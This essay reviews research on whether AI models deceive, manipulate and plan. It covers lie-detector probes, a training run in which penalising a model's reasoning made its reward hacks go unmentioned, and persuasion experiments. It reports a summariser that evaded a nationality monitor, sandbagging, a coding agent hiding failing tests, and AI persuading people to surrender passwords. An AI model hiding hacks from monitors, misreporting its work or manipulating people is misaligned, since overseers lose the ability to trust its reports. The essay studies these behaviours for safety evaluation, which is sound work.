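Some researchers object to saying that a model "knows" it is in a test. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) discuss an experiment in which models read transcripts and identified those from evaluations more accurately than chance. They compare this to an image classifier that can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones. That ability does not show that the classifier knows whether its own computer is indoors. The comparison is right for that experiment, but it fits the covert-action study less well, because there recognising a test changed what the models did next.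 On Ward's behavioural definition of belief, that change in behaviour is most of what it means to believe one is in a test.

### The comparison with ape language

Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Excitement grew until the psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped for the same result, recorded and counted every sign his own chimpanzee, Nim, made. He found that trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repeated request for an orange. The early researchers had relied on striking anecdotes and had not decided in advance what would count as language.

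The authors see similar faults in studies of scheming, beginning with a reliance on anecdotes. Park and colleagues, among many others, cite a test in which GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight. But a researcher had suggested the website used to hire the worker, and had to operate it because GPT-4 could not browse the web.

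They also find that many studies lack proper controls. In one, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. The researchers presented this as a warning about "sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming), but the result might only show that models follow instructions.

A related complaint is that a sinister story can make an ordinary result look alarming. If a model is told both to finish a task at all costs and to shut down, it will sometimes do one and sometimes the other. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver in the same way, and no one would worry. They also object to words such as "pretend" and "willing", since an actor can play a gangster convincingly without wishing to hurt anyone off stage.

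A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised studies accepted much of this but made two replies. One is that the need for controls depends on an experiment's purpose. Controls are essential for estimating how often a model will misbehave in practice. They matter less for refuting a claim that a model *always* behaves well, because one counterexample is enough. This is correct, but readers often treat a counterexample as an estimate of frequency, and researchers should expect them to.

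The second reply is that even if a model is like an actor playing characters, we can still ask what a character believes and wants. The helpful assistant that most users deal with is one such character, and its honesty matters even if the underlying network has no beliefs of its own. Another commenter added that describing strategic deception requires attributing mental states, which means taking Dennett's intentional stance. This is true of the philosophical definition, but Park's definition was written to avoid attributing mental states.

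The comparison with apes is a fair criticism of method, but it gives much less reason to think that scheming will turn out to be an illusion. Chimpanzees did not get better at grammar from one year to the next, whereas AI models improve quickly, so a negative result about one year's models is weak evidence about the next year's.

### Why lie detectors lack reliable labels

Reading a model's beliefs from its activations would avoid some of these arguments. Probes, the small programs that researchers used to find plans in a Sokoban-playing network, can also learn to sort true statements from false ones. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects, using activations from the 33-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. The probes then classified scientific statements, a subject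 left out of their training, with 81 to 83 per cent accuracy.

The researchers next put the word "not" into the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, worse than guessing. A probe unaffected by the negation would have scored about 18 per cent, so the negation had only a partial effect on these probes. Even after further training that included the original scientific statements and negated statements about companies, they reached only 53 to 60 per cent. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned something that usually goes along with truth rather than truth itself.

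A deception detector needs examples in which a model is known to be deceiving and others in which it is known to be honest. These are harder to establish than plain facts, which researchers can look up. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that hardly any example is clear enough. They identify two sources of doubt besides role-play.

Deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. A stick insect fools birds without doing anything, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining works, without any thought of what its owner will believe. A poker player who bluffs does consider what her opponent will believe, and only this kind of deception is strategic. Smith and colleagues describe a model that learned to summarise loan applications under a reward that secretly favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised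 any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. This fooled the monitor, but the model may only have learned what worked, as the dog did, without being strategic.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it maintained this claim under most questioning. In MASK, by contrast, models nearly always dropped their characters when asked to stop role-playing. If Gemini believed it was Qwen, its false answer was honest, and a researcher who labelled it a lie would be training the detector on a wrong label.

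*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) stipulates that a model's "default belief" is what its ordinary assistant character consistently answers when it has no incentive to lie. The paper checks for consistency by asking each question five times. It then counts any statement that contradicts the default belief as a lie, whatever character the model is playing. This definition is useful because two laboratories could apply it and get the same labels. But it would also count an actor playing a believer in a flat earth as lying, so a detector that matched the labels perfectly would still detect falsehoods rather than deception.

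The latest lie detectors are better, but still not good enough. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four of them on 31 models whose prompts led them to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. Cooney also trained 13 models to lie, and used their written reasoning to check that they believed the opposite of what they said. Every detector that used activations or word probabilities did much worse on these models. A language model that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 82 per cent. This was partly because Cooney had chosen models whose reasoning showed their beliefs.

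Even a detector with 82 per cent accuracy would be of little use where lies are rare. Suppose 1 report in 1,000 is a lie, and the detector correctly classifies 82 per cent of lies and 82 per cent of honest reports. It will raise about 220 false alarms for every lie it catches.

Detectors that look for false statements can also miss deception that uses only true ones. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably mislead without saying anything false, as Mary did. The coding agent could do the same by writing "All the tests I added pass" and not mentioning the older tests that failed.

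### When the written reasoning stops being a guide

Researchers get many of their best labels from written reasoning, since a model that writes "I'll hide this from the user" leaves little doubt. Google has shown how training can spoil this evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

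Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During a small run that was not part of any production model, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions that go with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run after the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall.

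A rough calculation shows how misleading the 61 per cent was. Of every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 were silent and 89 were open. If hacking rose by 26 per cent, there would be 126 hacks at the end, 46 silent and 80 open. Open hacks would have fallen by only a tenth, while silent ones would have quadrupled. The model seems to have used fewer telltale words even for many of the hacks it still discussed.

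Counting those words had some construct validity as a measure of hacking until training penalised the words. Dragan and Popa cite this case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Whether the silent hacks were deceptive again depends on the definition. Under the traditional definition of lying, a model cannot lie by leaving something out. Calling the hacks deceptive under the philosophical definition would require evidence that the model left them out in order to mislead the grader, but the figures fit a trained habit just as well. Under the behavioural definition, a pattern is deception if it regularly leads monitors to a false belief and was rewarded in training.

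### What would settle the dispute

Better experiments could show which definition is usable, though not what "deception" ought to mean. The formal definition can guide their design because it turns belief and intention into predictions about what an agent would do if circumstances changed. Researchers could return to the coding agent and change one circumstance at a time. The table shows what the agent would report under each explanation.

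| Change | Misread log | Trained to sound successful | Playing a role | Wants its work accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the failures plainly in the log | Admits failure | Claims success | Claims success | Claims success |
| Guarantee that the user will accept the work | Claims success | Claims success | Claims success | Has no reason to claim success |
| Say that the user will rerun the tests at once | Claims success, unless it rechecks | Claims success | Claims success | Probably admits failure |
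| End the role-play explicitly | Claims success | Claims success | Admits failure | Claims success |

The agent's other actions could also help show what it believes. If it claims that a function works but avoids calling that function in the rest of its code, it behaves as though it believes the function is broken. Smith and colleagues expect such evidence to be easier to find in agents than in chatbots, which only talk.

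Researchers could then look for the same belief in the activations. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), also by Herrmann and Levinstein, proposes four criteria for counting an internal representation as a belief. The representation should be accurate where the model is well informed, and coherent, so that it does not mark both a statement and its negation as true. It should work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it, so that changing it changes what the model does. The 2023 probes failed on negation, so they would not have met the coherence criterion.

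These experiments work only if the agent believes the changed circumstances. A model that recognises the test may admit failure every time, and a capable deceiver would have good reason to do so. Researchers would need to make the changes within ordinary tasks that show no sign of being a test, and repeat them with many wordings.

If an agent's reports followed one column of the table across all those variations, we could predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and intentions to it, and it would be hard to deny that it has them. If the results changed with every rewording, the agent would have no belief or intention stable enough for the philosophical definition to apply, and evaluators would have to rely on the behavioural one. Which result holds may well differ between models, and between plain facts about a test log and a model's long-term aims.

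On Park's definition, the item on deceiving humans in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would cover any chatbot that habitually flatters its users. If the item requires intent, a prosecutor would have to prove something that no present method can reliably establish. Legislators could avoid both problems with a narrower rule that limits how often a system's reports about its work contradict its logs. An inspector could check that without deciding what the system believed, but the rule would miss an agent that misled people with carefully chosen true statements.

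## Where does persuasion become manipulation?

People call it manipulation to mislead someone with carefully chosen truths, but also to wear her down by nagging, which can work without misleading her. A definition of manipulation therefore has to cover more than deception. It also has to exclude honest argument, since a system that changes minds with good evidence helps people. Most writers place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion, which offers reasons, and coercion, which leaves no acceptable alternative, but they disagree about where its borders lie.

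### Four accounts and their counterexamples

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, describes several attempts to define manipulation. One defines it as influence that bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest case, if it worked as well as people imagine. But this definition leaves out guilt trips, which work by making the target think about what she owes the other person. A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, which is far too broad because it includes graphic warnings about smoking and wearing a clean shirt to a job interview.

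Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The definition fits software well, because hardly anyone knows why a feed shows one post rather than another. But it doesn't cover a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the parent knows what is going on, even if they give in.

In 1996, Robert Noggle described manipulation as a kind of trickery. The manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them, for example by causing a false belief, or guilt that the situation doesn't justify. Iago does this to Othello. However, a man who truthfully warns a friend that he will sulk unless she cancels her trip may be manipulating her without tricking her.

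On a fourth account, manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. A doctor who makes it plain that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug fits this account. But Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring him, since Othello takes him for a helpful friend.

Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure covers all these cases, but it doesn't explain why one word applies to both. Noggle proposed in 2025 that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief or feeling, and pressure gets the target to act against her own better judgment. But giving in to a sulking friend can be sensible if the trip doesn't matter much, so pressure can work without causing a mistake. Shlomo Cohen concludes that no set of conditions fits every case, and that influences are manipulative to varying degrees. Cass Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is enough for legal purposes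 if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate. That seems right, but whoever drafts the law still has to choose those forms.

### Four questions about an AI system

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, deal with systems that manipulate people although no designer meant them to. They identify four things to examine. For a video app that a company trains to maximise watching time, the questions would be:

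- Incentive: would the app earn more reward in training by changing what its users want or believe?
- Intent: does it choose videos through something like planning for that change, or does the change happen by accident?
- Covertness: how far are users unaware of what the app is doing to them?
- Harm: are they worse off than they would otherwise have been?

All four are hard to answer. An incentive doesn't guarantee manipulation, since the app may never learn to exploit it. Intent raises the same difficulties as it does for deception. Researchers can ask users whether they noticed the app's influence, but the question may prompt them to say yes. Measuring harm requires comparing the app with an alternative, and the result depends on whether that alternative is a chronological feed, a rival's app or no app.

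Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. On their view, influence that the target knows about is persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she doesn't. The nagging teenager would then be coercing his parents, which stretches the meaning of coercion. The requirement could also matter in practice, because a definition limited to hidden influence would miss the open emotional pressure of a companion chatbot that begs its user not to log off.

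They also stress that manipulation can use true statements. Someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real, recent crashes.

### Sorting by technique

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, make neither intent nor covertness a condition. They classify a system's outputs by how they work on people. Rational persuasion provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. An output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

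1. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
2. It does this by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
3. It is likely to damage the person's autonomy or the quality of her decision-making.

They then rank groups of techniques by how much harm the process itself is likely to do. Deception ranks near the top, along with strategies such as fearmongering and gaslighting (making someone doubt her own sense of reality). Personalisation ranks lowest, because telling a traveller in a hurry that the train is faster is simply a good argument. Their list also includes cherry-picking, which covers the true stories about plane crashes.

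El-Sayed and colleagues separate harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. On their account, manipulation harms a person's autonomy even when it leaves her better off, while honest persuasion can lead to a harmful outcome. For example, a parent might follow honest, sound advice to serve a nutritious meal when nobody knows that the child is allergic to it.

This approach lets evaluators look for techniques in a transcript without working out what the system wanted. But the categories mix in practice, as when a fitness coach cites sound medical evidence and shames a client about his body in the same session. The definition also depends heavily on the third condition, since nearly all vivid speech appeals to some bias, and testers may disagree about when such an appeal damages a decision.

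### How rules and companies word it

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits manipulation by AI only if several conditions hold together:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
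3. Someone therefore takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability.

"Purposefully" seems to require intent, while "or effect" seems to make it unnecessary. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written about the draft Act, suggested that intent could mean a systematic pattern of behaviour that produces an outcome other than by accident, even without human-like reasoning. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which don't bind the courts, likewise recognise that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without its provider intending it. They exclude lawful persuasion from the ban, distinguishing it by its transparency and respect for autonomy.

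The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, focuses on large-scale manipulation. It lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that developers of the most capable models should assess, and describes it as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among powerful decision-makers. It mentions persuasion as well as deception as means, so the description relies on the word "distortion" to distinguish harmful manipulation from a very effective public health campaign.

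Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. A model reaches it if its manipulative capabilities could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Only the word "manipulative" refers to how the model changes beliefs and behaviour.

These texts are closer to the effects view. In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) say that the Act and the code define manipulation mainly by harmful outcomes, which they think is too narrow for testing a model before release. Testers can't cause the harm to find out whether a model would, and the same problem applies to the disempowerment clause of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

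### OpenAI drops persuasion

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. The 2023 trial version of its safety framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) tracks three areas and no longer includes persuasion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible to be tracked.

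OpenAI explained that persuasion did not meet these criteria, and that many of the problems it raises need society-wide solutions. It also said that its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, forbids using its products to manipulate political views, and that it has safeguards to support this rule. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a research subject under the framework. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a social and regulatory matter instead of a core risk.

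Large experiments have shown that persuasion can be measured. OpenAI's case is stronger on immediacy, because public opinion usually moves slowly and can move back. But that reasoning applies much better to elections than to a system that talks one employee into giving it a password. The usual argument about escape from human control assumes only that a system can persuade individuals in this way.

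### What the experiments measured

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people take part in short online debates against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received personal data about the participant. When GPT-4 had this data, it was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4 per cent of the time, excluding cases where the two were equally persuasive. The widely quoted "81 per cent" comes from the corresponding odds of 64.4 to 35.6, or 1.81 to 1. This figure is an increase in the odds of higher agreement and does not measure how far anyone's opinion moved.

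The preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reported that without the personal data, GPT-4's lead over people could easily have been due to chance. This doesn't show that the data made the difference, because one result can be statistically significant and another not, even when the gap between them is well within chance. The journal article had reported a significant gap between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it, but the *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew this because of a calculation error.

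A much larger study suggests that personalisation helps only slightly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked about political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a statement out of 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average, while the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points. More than a third of GPT-4o's immediate effect in the first experiment remained a month later.

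Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to concentrate on information. They moved opinion by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. But only 62 per cent of GPT-4o's claims were accurate under the information instruction, compared with 78 per cent under the others. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. The simplest explanation for the drop in accuracy is that a model producing many claims quickly will get more of them wrong.

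Akbulut and colleagues studied people's actions as well as their opinions. In nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro. A control group read one-sided information cards instead. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in every conversation. In some conversations they told it to use manipulative techniques, and in others they told it not to deceive anyone or invent anything.

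Even the models told not to deceive changed many participants' minds. The figures below show how many participants switched to the side the model or the cards supported after starting on the other side.

| Subject | After talking to a model told not to deceive | After reading cards |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 62% | 35% |
| Public policy | 46% | 31% |
| Supplement | 41% | 46% |

The difference for supplements could be due to chance. The cards were also unusually persuasive on that subject, perhaps because they looked like reviews from ordinary users. Still, Akbulut and colleagues found that success on one subject was a poor predictor of success on another, as one would expect on the no-scale view.

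Behaviour changed less consistently. About 60 per cent of those who had talked to one of these models about investments staked a small bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 52 per cent of those who read cards. After the policy conversations, 15 per cent donated some of their bonus, compared with 12 per cent of those who read cards, a difference that could be due to chance. A survey of opinions alone would have shown little of this difference between topics.

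A language model also checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies from models told to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the others. Yet both groups were about equally successful at changing opinions on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, but these are only correlations, and a model may appeal to fear when a conversation is already going badly.

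The counts themselves are unreliable. The checking model was 95 per cent accurate on clear examples but only 57 per cent on difficult ones. On a small sample of difficult cases, its agreement with human experts scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and agreement between experts and laypeople was slightly below chance. If people can't agree on which replies are manipulative, the counts are a weak measure of manipulation.

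| Study | Compared AI with | Changed opinions | Changed behaviour | Manipulative techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Human debaters | Measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | No persuasive conversation | Measured | Not measured | Checked accuracy only |
| Akbulut and colleagues | One-sided cards | Measured | Measured, with small stakes | Counted in policy conversations |

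The studies all found that conversation with an AI can shift opinions, but the sizes of the effects can't be ranked because the studies used different comparisons. The two larger studies also found that a model can persuade people without lying or manipulating. Only one study here measured behaviour, and its results depend on the subject.

### Two messages that each move opinion by five points

Suppose a city is considering a ban on wood-burning stoves, and average support is 50 out of 100. One message gives accurate figures for soot in the air. Another describes a wave of hospital deaths that never happened. Each message raises average support to 55, so each gets a persuasion score of 5, and the scores don't show which message was manipulative.

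This problem affects research. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards a hidden objective, and measures its effects by the change in the user's belief. This measure is reasonable in an experiment with a model built to manipulate, but it would not work as a test of whether an unknown model manipulates.

A persuasion score doesn't measure accuracy, so the obvious addition is a fact check. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of the features they tested would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. It would also make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with about 6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation would therefore rise from about one to between six and seven.

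Checking facts would not catch the true stories about plane crashes, so researchers could also split the readers of each message at random. Half would state their opinion straight away, and the other half would first learn which claims were false, what the message left out, and who wanted to persuade them and why. Let *S* be the shift in opinion in the first half and *R* the shift in the second. Then *S* − *R* is roughly the part of the effect that depended on readers not knowing these things.

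| Message | *S* | *R* | *S* − *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate figures | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Invented deaths | 5 | 1 | 4 |

(The values of *R* are invented for illustration.) The method would also work for the plane crashes, because readers would learn how many flights land safely. One weakness is that people often still partly believe a claim after a correction, which would make *S* − *R* too small. A correction may also make readers suspicious of everything, so readers of the accurate message should get a notice of similar length confirming its claims.

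Open pressure, such as nagging, needs a third measurement because it can work just as well on someone who is fully aware of it. Evaluators could count uses of such techniques, even though people disagree about difficult cases. They could also adapt a suggestion Carroll and colleagues make for recommendation systems, by asking people beforehand what influence they would welcome and afterwards whether they approve of the resulting change. The earlier answer is more trustworthy, since a really successful manipulator would also win the target's approval.

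### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

One report on the study by Salvi and colleagues was headlined *Scientists demonstrate that "AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality"* (Dolan, 2025). That was an overstatement, because GPT-4's opponents were other participants, not professional persuaders. Later work supports the claim better. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models were more persuasive than political consultants and than people who were paid to succeed. "Superhuman" is therefore a fair description for short written exchanges.

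It is harder to estimate how much more persuasive models could become. The rating scale sets one limit, since someone who starts at 60 out of 100 can rise by only 40 points, but no model's average effect has come near that limit. The 15.9 points are an estimate for the best combination of known methods, not a maximum. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that models trained with ten times as much computing power were, on average, 1.6 points more persuasive. If that trend continued, a gain of 10 more points would take about two million times as much computing power. But two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, so better training methods could produce that gain much sooner.

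There may also be a psychological limit. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* reports that gains in persuasiveness shrink as models get larger. It acknowledges that a 200-word message may be too short to reveal the largest models' full abilities.

Researchers can test whether persuasion has a ceiling on a defined task. They could fix the issues, the kind of participant and the length of the conversation, train successive models to be as persuasive as possible, and see whether the gains shrink towards a limit. A plateau in ten-minute conversations about politics would be good evidence of a ceiling for those conversations, but it would reveal little about how persuasive an AI companion could be to someone who has trusted it for a year.

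Such a test should track *S* and *R* separately, because honest persuasion can change the view of a careful reader who knows all the relevant facts only as far as those facts justify. If *R* levelled off over successive models while *S* kept rising, the newer models' extra influence would depend on people not knowing relevant facts.

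## Are the four separate abilities?

An AI system whose influence depends on people not knowing relevant facts is probably manipulating them, and may well be deceiving them. If it worked out beforehand what they would believe, it was also planning. One conversation can count as evidence of all three abilities, so a law that lists them separately may be naming the same thing three times.

Whether the four abilities are separate also affects how much danger a set of test results implies. Suppose there is one test for each ability, and half of all frontier models pass each test. About one model in sixteen would pass all four tests if the abilities are unrelated, but half would if they are all the same ability.

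### Overlaps by definition and overlaps in fact

The facts that a classical plan relies on or changes can include people's beliefs. For example, a thief who wants Anna out of the kitchen may know that she will go upstairs if she believes her phone is there. Telling her that her phone is upstairs is then an action that creates a false belief, and that belief is a precondition of her leaving. Strategic deception, such as a poker player's bluff, is planning of this kind. Anything that deceives strategically can therefore plan at least a little, so a finding that strategic deceivers are good planners is partly true by definition.

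Habitual deception, like that of the dog that whines at the door, does not require planning. For each of the six pairs of abilities, the table shows what follows from the definitions and what is a matter of fact.

| Pair | What holds by definition | What only evidence can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and deception | Strategic deception requires looking ahead to what someone will believe | Whether models that plan well with blocks also plan well with beliefs |
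| Planning and manipulation | Manipulation requires planning only if it requires intent | Whether AI manipulation usually comes from foresight or from habit |
| Deception and manipulation | On most accounts, deceiving people to steer their choices is manipulation | How often manipulators deceive and how often they use open pressure |
| Planning and independence | Finishing a long project alone requires follow-through | Whether it also requires looking ahead |
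| Deception and independence | Nothing | Whether agents that exceed their permission hide it |
| Manipulation and independence | Nothing | Whether agents work on people to get more freedom |

Independence overlaps least with the others, partly because permission is not an ability at all.

Even where a definition guarantees that two abilities overlap, it doesn't settle how much. A model could be very good at planning how to move blocks, because each move has the same effect every time, but poor at planning how to deceive someone, because the effect of a lie depends on the listener. Only tests can show whether real models are like this.

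### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have a standard way to check whether two names refer to different properties. Tests of the same property should agree closely (convergent validity), and tests of different properties should agree less (discriminant validity). For example, two bathroom scales should rank a group of people in nearly the same order, while a tape measure should rank them by height in a rather different order, although taller people tend to be heavier.

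Two tests may agree only because they share a method. For example, a good guesser does well on any multiple-choice exam, whatever the subject. To address this, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959 to measure every property by every method and compare all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

Suppose researchers test many models on planning and on the ability to deceive. They test each ability once with multiple-choice questions and once in a simulated office, where a language model grades the result. The four tests form six pairs, and the table gives three invented sets of correlations that the researchers might find between the tests in each pair.

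| Pair of tests | If there are two abilities | If there is one ability | If only the format matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, in both formats | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Deception, in both formats | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Planning and deception, both multiple-choice | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Planning and deception, both in the office | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Multiple-choice planning, office deception | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
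| Office planning, multiple-choice deception | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

If the tests measure two abilities, scores on tests of the same ability correlate strongly across formats, and all the other correlations are much lower. If they measure one ability, a planning test predicts a deception score about as well as it predicts another planning score. The results in the last column mostly reflect how good the models are at multiple-choice questions.

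Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this reasoning to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They could not fill in a complete matrix because the benchmarks were not designed to cover every property by every method. Instead, they grouped the benchmarks under eleven labels, such as reasoning, knowledge and bias, and compared how each benchmark ranked the models.

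Their results for capabilities look like the one-ability column. Reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with each other, and summarisation was the only capability distinct from the rest. Safety benchmarks often failed the convergent half of the check. Two benchmarks for bias, or two for refusing harmful requests, frequently had correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues add that this need not mean the tests are bad, since "bias" may cover several unrelated things.

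Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared label did. When the researchers compared only benchmarks graded by a language model with all the others, the label did not detectably help predict agreement.

One popular bias test also seems to measure reasoning ability. Its questions resemble "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?", where the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may reason badly. Model rankings on this test agreed better with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks.

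None of the eleven labels is planning, deception or manipulation, and Desai and colleagues left out every task that takes more than one exchange, so their study cannot show whether the four abilities are separate. It does show that when two tests have different names, this is very weak evidence that they measure different abilities.

### What a general factor leaves over

Separate abilities can still correlate if a general factor contributes to both. Suppose a planning test and a deception test each correlate 0.8 with the general factor. If nothing else connects them, they should correlate 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other. If researchers observe 0.66, only 0.02 is left for anything that planning and deception share beyond general ability. To put this on the usual scale, divide it by the share of variation that the general factor does not explain:

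(0.66 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.06

A correlation of 0.06 is close to zero. This would be hard to explain if the deception test was meant to measure *strategic* deception, because any special skill at planning should raise both scores.

However, it would not prove that planning and deception are the same ability. The general factor explains 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the variation in each test, and the other 36 per cent could be a specific skill or noise. A second planning test would help to tell which. If it also correlates 0.8 with the general factor, but 0.85 with the first planning test, the same calculation gives (0.85 − 0.64)/0.36, or about 0.58. The two planning tests would then share something that general ability doesn't explain.

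AI models' test scores share a large common factor. Ilić and Gignac (2023) found a single general factor in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, similarly reduced benchmark results to a few underlying numbers, which they used to relate computing power to more complex abilities.

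The research group Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into one index. According to its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a model's position on the index predicts its scores on the individual benchmarks very well. The main pattern that remains after accounting for general capability is "Claudiness", jokingly named after Anthropic's Claude models.

Epoch AI also reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. If a general factor alone produced the 0.68, the calculation above gives a correlation of (0.79 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.34, between benchmarks in the same category after removing that factor. This estimate is rough because it treats the medians as if they came from one typical pair of benchmarks. The result suggests that specific skills exist but matter much less than the general factor.

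### Why correlations across models can mislead

These results support the one-scale view, but less strongly than they seem to. Vocabulary and shoe size correlate well among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age. Epoch AI warns of the same effect in its data, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

The effect can be large. Suppose a sample has twenty models from 2023 and twenty from 2026, and planning and persuasion scores are uncorrelated within each year. If the newer models average three within-year standard deviations higher on both tests, the correlation across all forty is about 0.69. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found strong positive correlations among 14 benchmarks, but the 39 models came out between 2019 and 2025, so general progress over those years could account for much of the pattern.

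Noise has the opposite effect. If chance accounts for 30 per cent of the variation in each of two tests, their scores will correlate at only 0.7 even if both tests otherwise measure exactly the same ability, and a careless reader may conclude that there are two abilities. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and reports that the overall scores contain substantial noise.

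Even among models released in the same month and measured with noiseless tests, a correlation between planning and deception may be weak evidence that a model uses the same machinery for both. Across cars, top speed correlates with braking power because makers of expensive cars pay for both good engines and good brakes, yet a mechanic can disconnect one without affecting the other. AI developers likewise spend money on many skills at once, and often train on similar text, so a correlation across their models may reflect how they spend.

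### Scales for what a task demands

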